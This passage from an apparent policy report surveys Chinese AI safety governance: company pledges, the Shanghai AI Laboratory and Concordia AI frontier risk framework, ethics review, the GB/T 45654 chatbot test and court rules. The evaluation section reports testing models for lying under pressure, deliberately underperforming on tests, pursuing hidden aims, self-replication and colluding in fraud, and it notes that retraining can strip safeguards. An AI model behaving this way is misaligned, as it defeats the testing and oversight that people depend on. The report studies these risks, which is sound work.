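| Open-source models | No specific promise | "Appropriate safety measures" |
| Research | Study risks; use AI on global challenges | Much the same, with agents and robots named |

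The most important difference is that the Seoul signatories promised to stop if they cannot make a model safe enough. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* describes this as a commitment not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot sufficiently mitigate. If a developer finds that its new model can break into hospital networks, and every safeguard it adds fails within an hour, a Seoul signatory should hold the model back, while a company that signed only the Chinese text should warn the public and manage the risk but could still release it.

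Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show that it welcomed AI. The membership may also have mattered, since a telecoms operator that uses AI in its call centres has little need for a rule on models that could cause a catastrophe. The Chinese text is of more practical use to such a company because it covers data and infrastructure more thoroughly.

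Singer sees "a surprising consensus" between American and Chinese developers. China Media Project objects that the Communist Party's political goals for AI seriously constrain individual companies and scientists. A Chinese company could therefore sincerely agree with Anthropic about red-teaming and still have to give way if the party wanted something else. This objection does not refute Singer's comparison of the texts, but it is a good reason not to use them to predict what companies will do.

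The Seoul text is more strictly worded, but AI Frontiers reported that none of its Chinese signatories had fulfilled their commitments by late 2025. It also found compliance patchy around the world.

### Red lines, yellow lines and zones

In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which supplied the thresholds that AIIA had left out. Version 2.0 followed in July 2026. The framework sets out six stages for developers: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the model, evaluating the result, reducing the risk and governing the whole process. It covers misuse, accidents, loss of control, and systemic risks, which arise from the interaction of many systems.

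A red line marks an unacceptable outcome. A yellow line is an early warning that a model has acquired an ability that could lead to such an outcome. Evaluators draw these lines by considering where the model will run, who or what might cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would make that harm possible.

In a hypothetical example, the red line might be an AI-enabled attack that shuts down a region's hospitals. The evaluator works backwards from that outcome and finds that most would-be attackers fail at the step of turning a known software flaw into a working attack. A model that cannot do this step stays in the green zone. One that can do it without human help crosses the yellow line, even if it could not complete the rest of the attack. It enters the red zone if the evaluator concludes that the whole attack has become feasible.

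The zone determines how the developer should respond. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) adapted these responses for open-weight models. Concordia AI wrote this companion framework with Z.ai, formerly known abroad as Zhipu.

| Zone | Model that stays on the company's servers | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine use with continuous monitoring | Full release with documentation |
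| Yellow | Stronger safeguards and controlled access | Staged release, or access only for approved users |
| Red | Suspend development or use | Suspend release; no recall if the weights are already public |

Tse and colleagues also want lower lines for open-weight models. A company can judge a model it runs on its own servers with all the safeguards on, but it should judge an open-weight model by what a capable attacker could get out of it after retraining. They cite research in which training on a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training. In another case, further training on as few as ten unrelated examples brought back dangerous knowledge that developers had tried to make models forget. Filtering the training data has held up better, although a user can still give the model the missing information.

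This scheme depends too much on judgement. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic" decision that weighs a model's dangers against society's ability to absorb them, including its cyber defences and biosecurity, but they give no formula for it. Two developers could place the same model in different zones, and a developer eager to release has a reason to be optimistic about society's resilience.

### What the evaluations found

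Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the first version to 18 models and published the results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Thirteen of the models had open weights and five were proprietary. They ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters and came from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The researchers first measured general ability on 12 benchmarks, partly with software from the British government's AI Security Institute, and then tested seven areas of risk.

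| Risk area | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Breaking into servers to find a hidden text; building a working attack from a flaw | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical | Finding errors in laboratory protocols; hazardous knowledge; refusals | Yellow zone not ruled out for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models in conversation | Most models in the yellow zone |
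| Deception | Lying under pressure; doing badly on a test on purpose | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Pursuing a hidden aim while appearing to follow the official one | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several agents committing fraud together | No zone assigned |

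No model crossed a red line. This is only partly reassuring, because an evaluator can miss an ability that a more persistent attacker would find, and safety scores on cyber offence, persuasion and collusion gradually worsened in newer models. The results are also limited evidence about the 17 signatories as a group, because only Alibaba and DeepSeek had models in the sample, and the results came from the laboratory's tests rather than the developers' own disclosures.

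The laboratory's update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), used harder cyberattack scenarios and looked at agents that go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools. It also tested ways to reduce the risks. But it covered only five areas and left out collusion, as well as biological and chemical risks, where the earlier results had been least certain.

Concordia AI tracks developers more continuously through a monitoring platform, described in *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. The platform began in 2025 with models from 15 developers around the world and covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that by May 2026 safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had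 risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform in July, so changes to the tests may explain part of the rise. Even so, the reassuring results of July 2025 cannot be used to judge the models of late 2026.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Several of the bodies behind these pledges and tests belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which China launched alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries, but is a coalition of existing institutions rather than a new agency. Its Chinese name literally means "network", according to AI Frontiers. Tsinghua University is the hub, and the members include Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and BAAI, which published the Beijing AI Principles.

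Some of the leaders were also involved in the 2019 work, including Zeng Yi, who led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles, and Xue Lan, who directed the national expert committee. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, is the main public spokesperson.

Companies renewed their commitments under CnAISDA in July 2025. Its founding document calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, which are similar to the yellow lines. But when AI Frontiers wrote about CnAISDA, it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese, and it was not set up to do significant research or testing itself. It mainly represented China in international discussions.

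CnAISDA has continued to bring experts together. Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a workshop on evaluations and standards for critical infrastructure that CnAISDA organised at the 2026 World AI Conference. Such a workshop can help experts agree on a test, but it does not give CnAISDA the power to make a company take one. CnAISDA also includes CAICT, which helps run the pledges, so it would not be an ideal judge of whether companies keep them.

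### What developers have disclosed

Developers outside China often publish a system card with a new model, describing the model's abilities, the safety tests it went through and the problems that remain. Some also publish a safety policy that explains in advance which results would make them delay a release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the American evaluator METR, lists twelve such policies, none from a mainland Chinese developer. The list does include Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, so the practice was not confined to the West.

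The December 2025 *AI Safety Index*, a scorecard from the American non-profit Future of Life Institute, credited Z.ai with sharing more about how it assesses risks. But its reviewers found that across the industry, including at American companies, disclosures neglected key categories of risk and outside reviews were far from independent.

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and published a peer-reviewed paper about it in *Nature* that September. Tse and colleagues cite the paper for finding that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if a user gets past the safeguards, and that further training can weaken those safeguards. DeepSeek deserves credit for publishing these findings, but by then anyone had been able to download the model for almost eight months.

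Concordia AI reports that the first 2026 results from CAICT's anonymised tests covered agents that run on a user's own device. These agents rarely produced harmful text, but many struggled to refuse instructions to carry out harmful tasks. However, companies register for the assessments themselves, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so a developer with weak safeguards can choose not to take part.

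### The delayed release of GLM-5.3

The clearest case of a Chinese developer changing its conduct for safety reasons came in August 2026. Z.ai had trained its model GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai judged the model so good at this that it postponed releasing the weights by two weeks. During the delay, only selected security partners could use the model's most sensitive functions.

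Z.ai also opened a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as a reason to delay releasing weights, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Wagner is knowledgeable but not fully independent, since Concordia AI later wrote the open-weight framework with Z.ai.

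Z.ai seems to have acted without a government order. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials had not considered the open release of DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 or Z.ai's own GLM-5.2 an unacceptable risk. The delay is therefore better evidence of self-discipline than any signed pledge, because it set the company back, if only by two weeks, in a fast-moving market.

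Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights also shows how little such a delay can achieve. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security exploits. Two weeks is very little time for hundreds of projects, many run by volunteers, to repair their software. Once the weights were out, an attacker could retrain the model to ignore its safeguards. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks, which measure how well a model attacks but not how long its safeguards last.

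Other developers have taken smaller steps. In October 2026, Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had set up a new safety department and that Moonshot AI had curbed the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. ByteDance's department will be easier to assess once it has delayed or changed a product.

### Whether the promises have outrun disclosure

In December 2024 the companies promised to test their models, disclose their safety measures and share their research on new risks. Since then, the most detailed public test results on Chinese models have come from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, while CAICT has withheld names. Most signatories have not published a policy that says when they would hold back a model. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company is keeping its promises.

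Companies outside China also fall short, as both AI Frontiers and the Future of Life Institute confirm, so weak disclosure is not a peculiarly Chinese failing. But that does not help a hospital in Chengdu decide whether a model is safe to buy, and the twelve policies on METR's list show that developers can publish more.

Tse and colleagues make a better argument, that open weights are themselves a form of transparency. Outsiders can examine the model directly, compare its behaviour with the developer's claims and attack it as a criminal would. This has happened with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which evaluators could test without the company's permission. An evaluation covered in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* found it only a few months behind the leading American models in ability, but far behind in safety.

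But outsiders can start this work only after the release, when the developer can no longer take the model back. They also can't learn from the weights what was in the training data, what the company's own testers found, why its managers decided to release the model, or what safety measures the company took. The signatories did promise to disclose their safety measures.

CAICT already has the names and could close part of the gap by publishing them in its results. Fewer companies might then register for its tests, at least at first. But buyers would also learn something if a company withdrew for that reason.

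## How guidance becomes ethics review, standards and law

Besides relying on companies to keep their promises, Chinese authorities can have an ethics committee apply a principle to each project, turn the principle into a test that a product must pass, or write it into law.

### Agile governance

"Agile governance" (敏捷治理) means adjusting rules as the technology changes instead of waiting for a complete set. The expert committee made it the last of the National Governance Principles in 2019. In article 5 of the Ethical Norms, the same committee added a warning against unrealistic plans and the pursuit of quick results. The party leadership and the State Council gave the most practical definition in their 2022 opinions on the ethics of science and technology. They asked officials to track ethical risks and warn of them early, adjust norms and methods promptly, and respond quickly and flexibly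 to new problems.

None of these definitions includes a deadline or specifies who has to act, so practice shows more clearly what the term means. The law scholar Wen Yuheng told CCTV News that three versions of the Safety Governance Framework in three years reflect a rhythm of "small steps, fast runs" (小步快跑). Sheehan found a similar pattern in binding rules, where regulators wrote several narrow regulations in a row and reused the same tools in each, above all the algorithm registry.

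This approach lets officials correct mistakes early. In April 2023, the CAC proposed requiring the training data and output of generative AI to be "true and accurate", a standard Sheehan thought chatbots might never meet. Three months later, the final rules required providers only to take effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable.

The drawback is that rules stay provisional for a long time. The generative AI rules are still "interim" after more than three years, and the two sets of ethics review measures described below are "trial" versions. Companies have to follow them without knowing how long they will last.

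### Ethics review, from opinions to measures

In an ethics review, a committee examines a project before it starts and can refuse permission. Hospitals have long used such reviews for medical experiments. The 2022 opinions extended the idea and named AI, medicine and the life sciences as areas of particular concern.

The Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), which nine other bodies also signed, set out a procedure for these reviews. Under the April 2023 draft, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews (Draft for Feedback)*, a project that might endanger health, the environment, public order or sustainable development could need a review even if it involved no human subjects or laboratory animals. Software projects could therefore need one too.

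The industry ministry and nine other departments then wrote separate measures for AI. They consulted on a draft in August 2025 and adopted the final text on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)*. The ministry announced the measures on 3 April, and they took effect on the date of issue.

The measures are in force, but officials are still working out how to apply them. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that the industry ministry started a pilot in May 2026 in provincial-level regions that have national AI pilot zones. These regions are to carry out reviews, organise second reviews by experts and help develop standards for assessing ethical risk. According to GMT8 Press, they should also build an "agile governance network" linking ministries, provinces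 and cities.

The link to earlier guidance is partly explicit. Article 1 of the AI measures cites the 2022 opinions and the 2023 measures. The first five of the seven principles in Article 3 come from the 2022 opinions. The other two, on privacy and on "controllable and trustworthy" AI, match requirements in the Ethical Norms. The ministries do not cite the norms, so this link is an inference, though the wording makes it a fairly safe one.

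### An insulin pump before the committee

Suppose a private company is developing software that reads a diabetic patient's blood sugar and sets the dose on an insulin pump without a person approving it. The procedure in this hypothetical case comes from the measures as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*.

The project leader first applies to the company's own ethics committee. If the company has no committee, or its committee cannot handle the review, the company hires an outside service centre. The application describes the algorithm, the data and their sources, the tests, the funding and the intended patients. It also includes a risk assessment, an emergency plan and a signed promise to follow ethical rules.

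The committee then chooses a procedure. Two members can review a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life, or a minor change to an approved plan. In a public emergency, the committee should generally decide within 72 hours. Neither procedure applies to the pump, so at least five members have to meet, including experts in AI, its applications, ethics and law. They may invite outside advisers, who cannot vote.

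| Criterion | What the committee might ask about the pump |
|---|---|
| Human well-being | Do the benefits of steadier blood sugar justify the risk of a wrong dose? |
| Fairness | Did the training data include children and elderly patients? |
| Controllability and trustworthiness | What happens if the sensor slips, and can the patient override a dose? |
| Transparency | Do patients know how the software decides and when it may fail? |
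| Accountability | Do the logs show which reading led to which dose? |
| Privacy | Who can see the patient's health data? |

The committee has 30 days, or longer in complex cases, to approve the project, reject it or approve it with changes, such as adding a button that stops the pump. The project leader has three working days to appeal. If the grounds are sufficient, the committee makes a new decision within seven working days.

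Approval is not enough for the pump, because the ministries require a second review by outside experts for three kinds of development:

- systems that integrate humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications that can influence public opinion, mobilise people or shape "social consciousness";
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

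The pump belongs in the third group and perhaps also the first. The company therefore applies to its provincial authority, whereas an enterprise owned by the central government would apply to the relevant ministry. An expert group checks whether the committee's opinion is reasonable and follows the rules, and responds within 30 days. The committee makes the final decision based on the experts' opinion. It must then check on the project at least every six months, instead of every twelve, and can suspend or end it if the risks change.

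The measures do not define "highly autonomous". If the software only suggested a dose and the patient pressed a button to confirm it, the company could argue that no second review was needed. This encourages developers to keep a person involved, but also to add a button that patients will press without thinking. A careful committee would ask how often patients in the trial rejected a dose.

The first reviewers work for the organisation they review. The measures require the organisation to ensure that they can work independently, and a service centre may not carry out both reviews of the same project. The second review is a stronger safeguard, but under article 26 a project may skip it if the rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media or generative AI already make ethical compliance part of registration or approval. A public chatbot is on the list for second review because it can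 shape opinion, but it may go through the CAC's filing process instead of review by an expert group.

Geopolitechs' introduction to its translation makes the measures sound stricter than they are. It describes a new requirement to submit proof of ethics review when filing an algorithm, and rules that give platform workers a human override, but the measures contain neither. They also set no fines of their own. Article 32 leaves penalties to existing laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal information.

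### Standards that came from guidance, and standards that came from law

In January 2025, only four months after the first version of the Safety Governance Framework came out, TC260 published a draft "AI Safety Standards System", which maps the existing and future standards needed to put the framework into practice. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does.

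Risk grading is the best example of guidance developing into a formal standard. Ten days after releasing version 2.0 of the framework, which introduced the three grading factors, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard on risk grading. It published a draft for comment in July 2026, within ten months of the invitation.

Sheehan and Singer also mention the labelling of AI-generated content, but that requirement is older than the framework. It began as a binding rule, and the standard on how to comply came later. The CAC's 2022 rules on synthetic media required a conspicuous label wherever content might mislead the public. TC260 issued a practical guide to labelling in 2023. A mandatory national standard took effect in September 2025, together with new labelling measures, and covers both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata.

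The same is true of the most detailed safety test. TC260 published an early version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), in February 2024, half a year before the framework. The final version is a national standard, GB/T 45654, which took effect on 1 November 2025 and is available in English translation as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Its main purpose is to support the filing of services that can shape public opinion, and it lists the 2023 generative AI rules among its references.

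The "T" means that the standard is recommended, so a developer could in theory show in some other way that its chatbot is safe. But an official deciding on a filing will probably find it easier to accept the standard test than to assess a new one. Several of the companies that take the test helped to write it. The drafting organisations include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

### A chatbot takes the test

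The developer prepares its own banks of test questions and updates them at least once a month. Assessors then draw random samples. The figures below are minimum sizes, and the last column shows how many failures a sample of that size allows.

| Test | Question bank | Sample checked by people | Pass mark | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable | 100 |
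| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused | 15 |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused | 15 |
| Training data | Not applicable | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable | 160 |

Software checks another 1,000 answers, with the same 90 percent pass mark. It also checks at least a tenth of the training data, and 98 percent of that sample must be acceptable. Before these checks, developers should reject any data source with more than 5 percent "illegal and unhealthy" content.

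Suppose a new chatbot gives 62 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. The other 93.8 percent are acceptable, so it passes the first test. It refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 96 percent, and passes again. But it also refuses 21 of the 300 questions it should answer, or 7 percent, so it fails.

The developer loosens the filter and repeats the tests. The chatbot now refuses only 9 of the questions it should answer (3 percent), which passes, but only 282 of those it should refuse (94 percent), which fails. After more training, it refuses 287 of the questions it should refuse (95.7 percent) and 13 of those it should answer (4.3 percent), and passes both tests.

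A chatbot has to answer questions about China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health, so a developer cannot pass by blocking every sensitive subject. The chatbot has to discuss Chinese history without saying anything the standard prohibits. This takes more work than refusing to answer and gives the authorities more influence over what users read.

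### Which risks the test covers

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern "core socialist values", which cover terrorism, violence and pornography as well as subversion and separatism. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern the rights of other people, including their health, privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

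The bank must include at least 50 questions on each of the first 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the developer can choose the subjects of the remaining 870.

Suppose the developer includes only the minimum of 140 questions on other people's rights. A random sample of half the bank will contain about 70 of them. The chatbot could answer all 70 badly, for example by giving dangerous health advice and revealing private addresses, and still score 93 percent if it made no other mistakes. If it instead answered every question on the eight risks under "core socialist values" badly, it would fail about 200 questions and score at most 80 percent. The refusal test widens the difference because its questions need to cover only the first 17 risks.

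A real chatbot is unlikely to fail so unevenly, and a conscientious developer can add questions on health and privacy. A separate minimum score for each risk would still be a simple improvement.

None of the 31 risks concerns what a system does, and the standard has no question bank for hacking, self-copying, deceiving testers or resisting shutdown. It does not list weapons knowledge as a separate risk, though questions about terrorism might touch on it. Developers have to check their models for backdoors, but assessors verify this from technical plans and records. The test therefore covers little of the material on catastrophic risks and agents that TC260 added to its framework.

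A reasonable explanation is that the standard dates from April 2025 and deals with services that generate content. It is also unclear how strictly officials apply even the existing requirements. CSET's translators doubt that the more demanding ones can be enforced while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

### Binding rules on algorithms and generative AI

The rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, contain the closest legal equivalents to several of the 2019 principles. Users can switch off personalised recommendations, delete the tags that a platform uses to profile them, and get an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on their interests. Platforms may not use algorithms to charge customers unreasonably different prices. They must also offer a mode for minors and adapt their services for elderly people, as the lawyers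 Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026) explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview of Chinese AI regulation.

These provisions match the principles on fairness and the right to choose, but that doesn't mean the principles led to them. Sheehan traces the regulation to a party backlash in 2017 against ByteDance's news apps, whose algorithms weakened the party's control over what people read. Officials added protection for delivery workers after a public outcry about dangerous schedules, and the ban on price discrimination during a campaign against large technology companies. Concern about deepfakes also dates back to 2017–2019. This history weakens Singer's claim that the Joint Pledge was a foundation for both sets of rules, although AIIA's members may have influenced the details.

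The CAC and six other bodies issued the generative AI measures in July 2023. Providers have to use lawful training data, prevent discrimination, respect privacy and make their services more transparent. If a service can influence public opinion, its provider also has to assess its security and file its algorithm with the authorities. The measures cover services offered to the public in China, so they don't apply when a laboratory trains and tests a powerful model internally. They therefore offer little protection against a model that causes damage before its release.

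The CAC enforces its rules. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against misuse of AI, it took action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to the July 2026 issue of *人工智能月刊*, a monthly digest by the law firm Merits & Tree. Binding rules on AI services that imitate human interaction took effect in July 2026. They are the closest legal match to the Beijing drafters' concern about how people adjust emotionally to AI, though that link is also an inference.

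### The Cybersecurity Law and the guidelines for agents

An amended Cybersecurity Law, passed by the national legislature, took effect on 1 January 2026. Merits & Tree described it in its January issue as a foundation for AI governance. Article 20 of the law commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision.

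The article gives the state tasks but requires nothing specific of developers. It explicitly mentions ethical norms, the kind of text that the expert committee wrote, but doesn't make any existing norms binding. Its main value is that regulators can cite it when they write more detailed rules.

By contrast, the May 2026 guidelines for agents are specific about what developers should do, and even list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, The Straits Times reports. But as "implementation opinions" they are not enforceable in themselves. Their provision that users keep the final decision closely resembles the Ethical Norms' clause on human control. The provision will become a legal duty when a regulator includes it in a rule or a court uses it to decide whether a company was careless.

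### What the Supreme People's Court expects from judges

Courts already have to decide who pays when AI causes harm. On 7 September 2026, China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, issued its first set of rules on AI disputes, an opinion in 24 articles. According to the court's announcement, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), China has no dedicated AI law yet, so judges should make full use of existing laws such as the Civil Code. The opinion is guidance for judges and ranks below a formal judicial interpretation, but lower courts can be expected to follow it.

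Under article 3, a person or company is liable only if it was at fault, unless a law provides otherwise. In *规则转译* (2026), the legal scholar Sun Haoliang lists what judges should consider: how people use the system, how autonomous and transparent it is, how much harm it could do, and whether the harm could technically have been prevented.

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells users that a teacher was convicted of theft. The provider is not automatically liable for the first answer. Zhou Jiahai, who heads the Supreme People's Court's research office, explained in a Beijing News commentary, *最高法为AI划红线* (2026), that a provider cannot foresee every prompt or check every answer in advance. But once the teacher complains, the provider has to act promptly. If it lets the chatbot repeat the accusation, it is liable for the resulting damage. If a malicious user tricked the chatbot into making the accusation,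 that user is liable too.

Physical products come under product liability, where the injured person must prove a defect but doesn't have to prove carelessness. Judges should consider the product's purpose, its ability to learn and how much the user can control it. If an insulin pump with no override gives a patient a dangerous dose, the patient's lawyer could argue that the missing override was a defect. Whether a product is "controllable" would then affect who pays compensation, an effect that none of the 2019 principles had.

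The opinion also makes cases easier to prove. In copyright disputes, the claimant must first show that the AI produced the content and that it closely resembles the protected work. A developer that denies infringement must then provide evidence about its training data and how the model works, according to China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026). If a party refuses without good reason to hand over electronic evidence, judges may accept the other side's account of what it contains. This gives companies a reason to keep the records that AIIA and CAICT had long asked for.

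Developers of free, open-source code get more lenient treatment. Judges may find them not liable if they have publicly explained what the code does and what security risks it carries, People's Court Daily reports in *以人为本智能向善* (2026). The rule is in the opinion's intellectual property section and refers to code modules. Courts will have to decide in future cases whether it also protects a company that releases model weights if someone then uses them for fraud.

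The judges deliberately left some questions open, including whether AI-generated content can have copyright and whether training on protected works without permission is infringement. A second People's Court Daily article, *技术不是"免责牌"* (2026), explains that the court will first give guidance through reference cases and write rules once it has more experience. This applies agile governance to the courts, though artists whose work is already in a training set may see it only as delay.

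### Which principles have legal force

| Rule or standard | Earlier principle or guidance | Link |
|---|---|---|
| AI ethics review measures (2026) | 2022 opinions; Ethical Norms | Stated for the opinions, inferred for the norms |
| Risk-grading standard (draft, 2026) | Grading in the Safety Governance Framework | Inferred from its subject and timing |
| Content labelling (2022–2025) | Transparency | Inferred |
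| GB/T 45654 (2025) | Fairness, privacy and safety | Inferred; the stated link is to the 2023 generative AI measures |
| Recommendation algorithm rules (2021) | Fairness; the right to choose | Inferred |
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Fairness, privacy and transparency | Inferred |
| Cybersecurity Law, article 20 (2026) | Ethical norms in general | Stated, but without naming a text |
| Guidelines for agents (2026, not binding) | Human control, as in the Ethical Norms | Inferred |
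| Supreme People's Court opinion (2026) | "Safe and controllable"; shared responsibility | The announcement cites Xi Jinping's call for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI; inferred for responsibility |

None of the binding rules cites the Beijing AI Principles or the National Governance Principles as its source. When the authorities cite a source, it is the party leadership, the State Council or existing laws. The principles may have made certain ideas familiar to the people who wrote the rules, but no one can show that by comparing the texts.

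Several principles have no binding counterpart in Chinese AI rules:

- **Avoiding a "malicious AI race".** No rule limits how fast companies may develop more capable models.
- **Research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence.** Nobody has a legal duty to carry it out.
- **Harmony and "optimizing symbiosis".** An ethics committee may have to consider the environment, but no rule requires harmony between humans and machines or gives nature a claim against human interests.
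- **Protecting jobs.** The recommendation rules help workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. They do not oblige a company to retrain the people it replaces.
- **The right to halt an AI system at any time.** Users can switch off recommendations, and ethics committees ask whether users can intervene, but there is no general duty to provide a stop control.
- **Diverse development teams and insurance against harm.** Both remain suggestions from the Joint Pledge.

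### Plans for an AI law

A comprehensive law could fill some of these gaps. In July 2026, the state planning commission said it would speed up work on one, according to Merits & Tree. In August, a senior foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up its research on AI legislation, The Straits Times reported. Such a law would change the most for developers if it covered training and internal testing, which the 2023 measures leave out.

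Chinese scholars disagree about what such a law should contain. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, warns against building it around a list of risks. It argues that such lists treat distant and present dangers as if they would all arrive at once, and very different systems as if they were the same. The essay attributes many risks to a mismatch between a system's power to act (能) and its intelligence (智), and proposes that the law match both to the task.

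The insulin pump shows the appeal of this idea, because the danger comes from giving software direct control over a dose it may not be able to set correctly. But a legislator would still need a way to measure the mismatch between control and ability, whereas a company can at least check a list of known risks before it releases a product.

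## Whether the later frameworks are diplomacy or a guide to policy at home

TC260 may have written the Safety Governance Framework mainly to show foreign governments that China takes AI risks seriously. If so, foreign negotiators should treat its passages on loss of control as an opening position in talks. But TC260 may instead have written it mainly to tell Chinese regulators and companies what to prepare for, in which case Chinese developers should expect tests and standards on loss of control.

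### China's international documents

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in October 2023. Within a week, China's ambassador to the UN forwarded it to the secretary-general (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is about two pages long. On safety, it calls for a testing system based on levels of risk and for developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It also calls for countries to cooperate against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals, and for major powers to be prudent about military AI.

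Under the sovereignty provision, anyone who supplies AI to another country should obey its laws, and nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' "social systems and social order". Kenya could invoke the provision against a Chinese chatbot that breaks Kenyan law, but China could also invoke it against an American chatbot that criticises one-party rule.

On access for poorer countries, the ministry calls for open-source technology, equal rights to develop and use AI, and a stronger voice for developing countries in writing the rules. It also opposes "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that hold other countries back. American controls on chip exports are the obvious target, though the ministry does not name the United States.

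The Shanghai Declaration followed at the World AI Conference in July 2024, and the Global AI Governance Action Plan at the same conference a year later. Yao Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *全球人工智能治理趋势*, a Fudan University report, that global AI governance has since begun to move from statements of principle to institutions, training and projects. They add that safety has lost some priority worldwide as governments concentrate on development.

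| Document | Safety | Sovereignty | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | Human control; testing by level of risk | Obey local law; no interference through AI | Equal rights; open-source technology; more say in the rules |
| Shanghai Declaration (2024) | Mostly data security and privacy; AI that people can review and trace | Each country writes rules that suit its conditions | More representation; cooperation between North and South |
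| Global AI Governance Action Plan (2025) | Risk assessment, testing and shared information on threats | Respect for sovereignty as a general principle | Help with infrastructure, skills and open-source tools |
| Agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization (2026) | AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair" | The purposes of the UN Charter | Shared benefits; cooperation as the organisation's main task |

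The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the most concrete result so far. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). It will be an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, calls the agreement a treaty. Governments often have to ratify a treaty after signing it, and Xinhua gave no date for this one to take effect, so it is unclear whether WAICO has started work. In September, The Straits Times reported in a headline that Singapore was considering an invitation to join a "China-led AI bloc", presumably WAICO.

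None of these documents explains what a developer must do to keep a model under human control. A foreign official who wants to know what China means by "under human control" will find more in the Safety Governance Framework, which is one reason to suspect that the framework has a diplomatic purpose.

### The evidence for diplomacy

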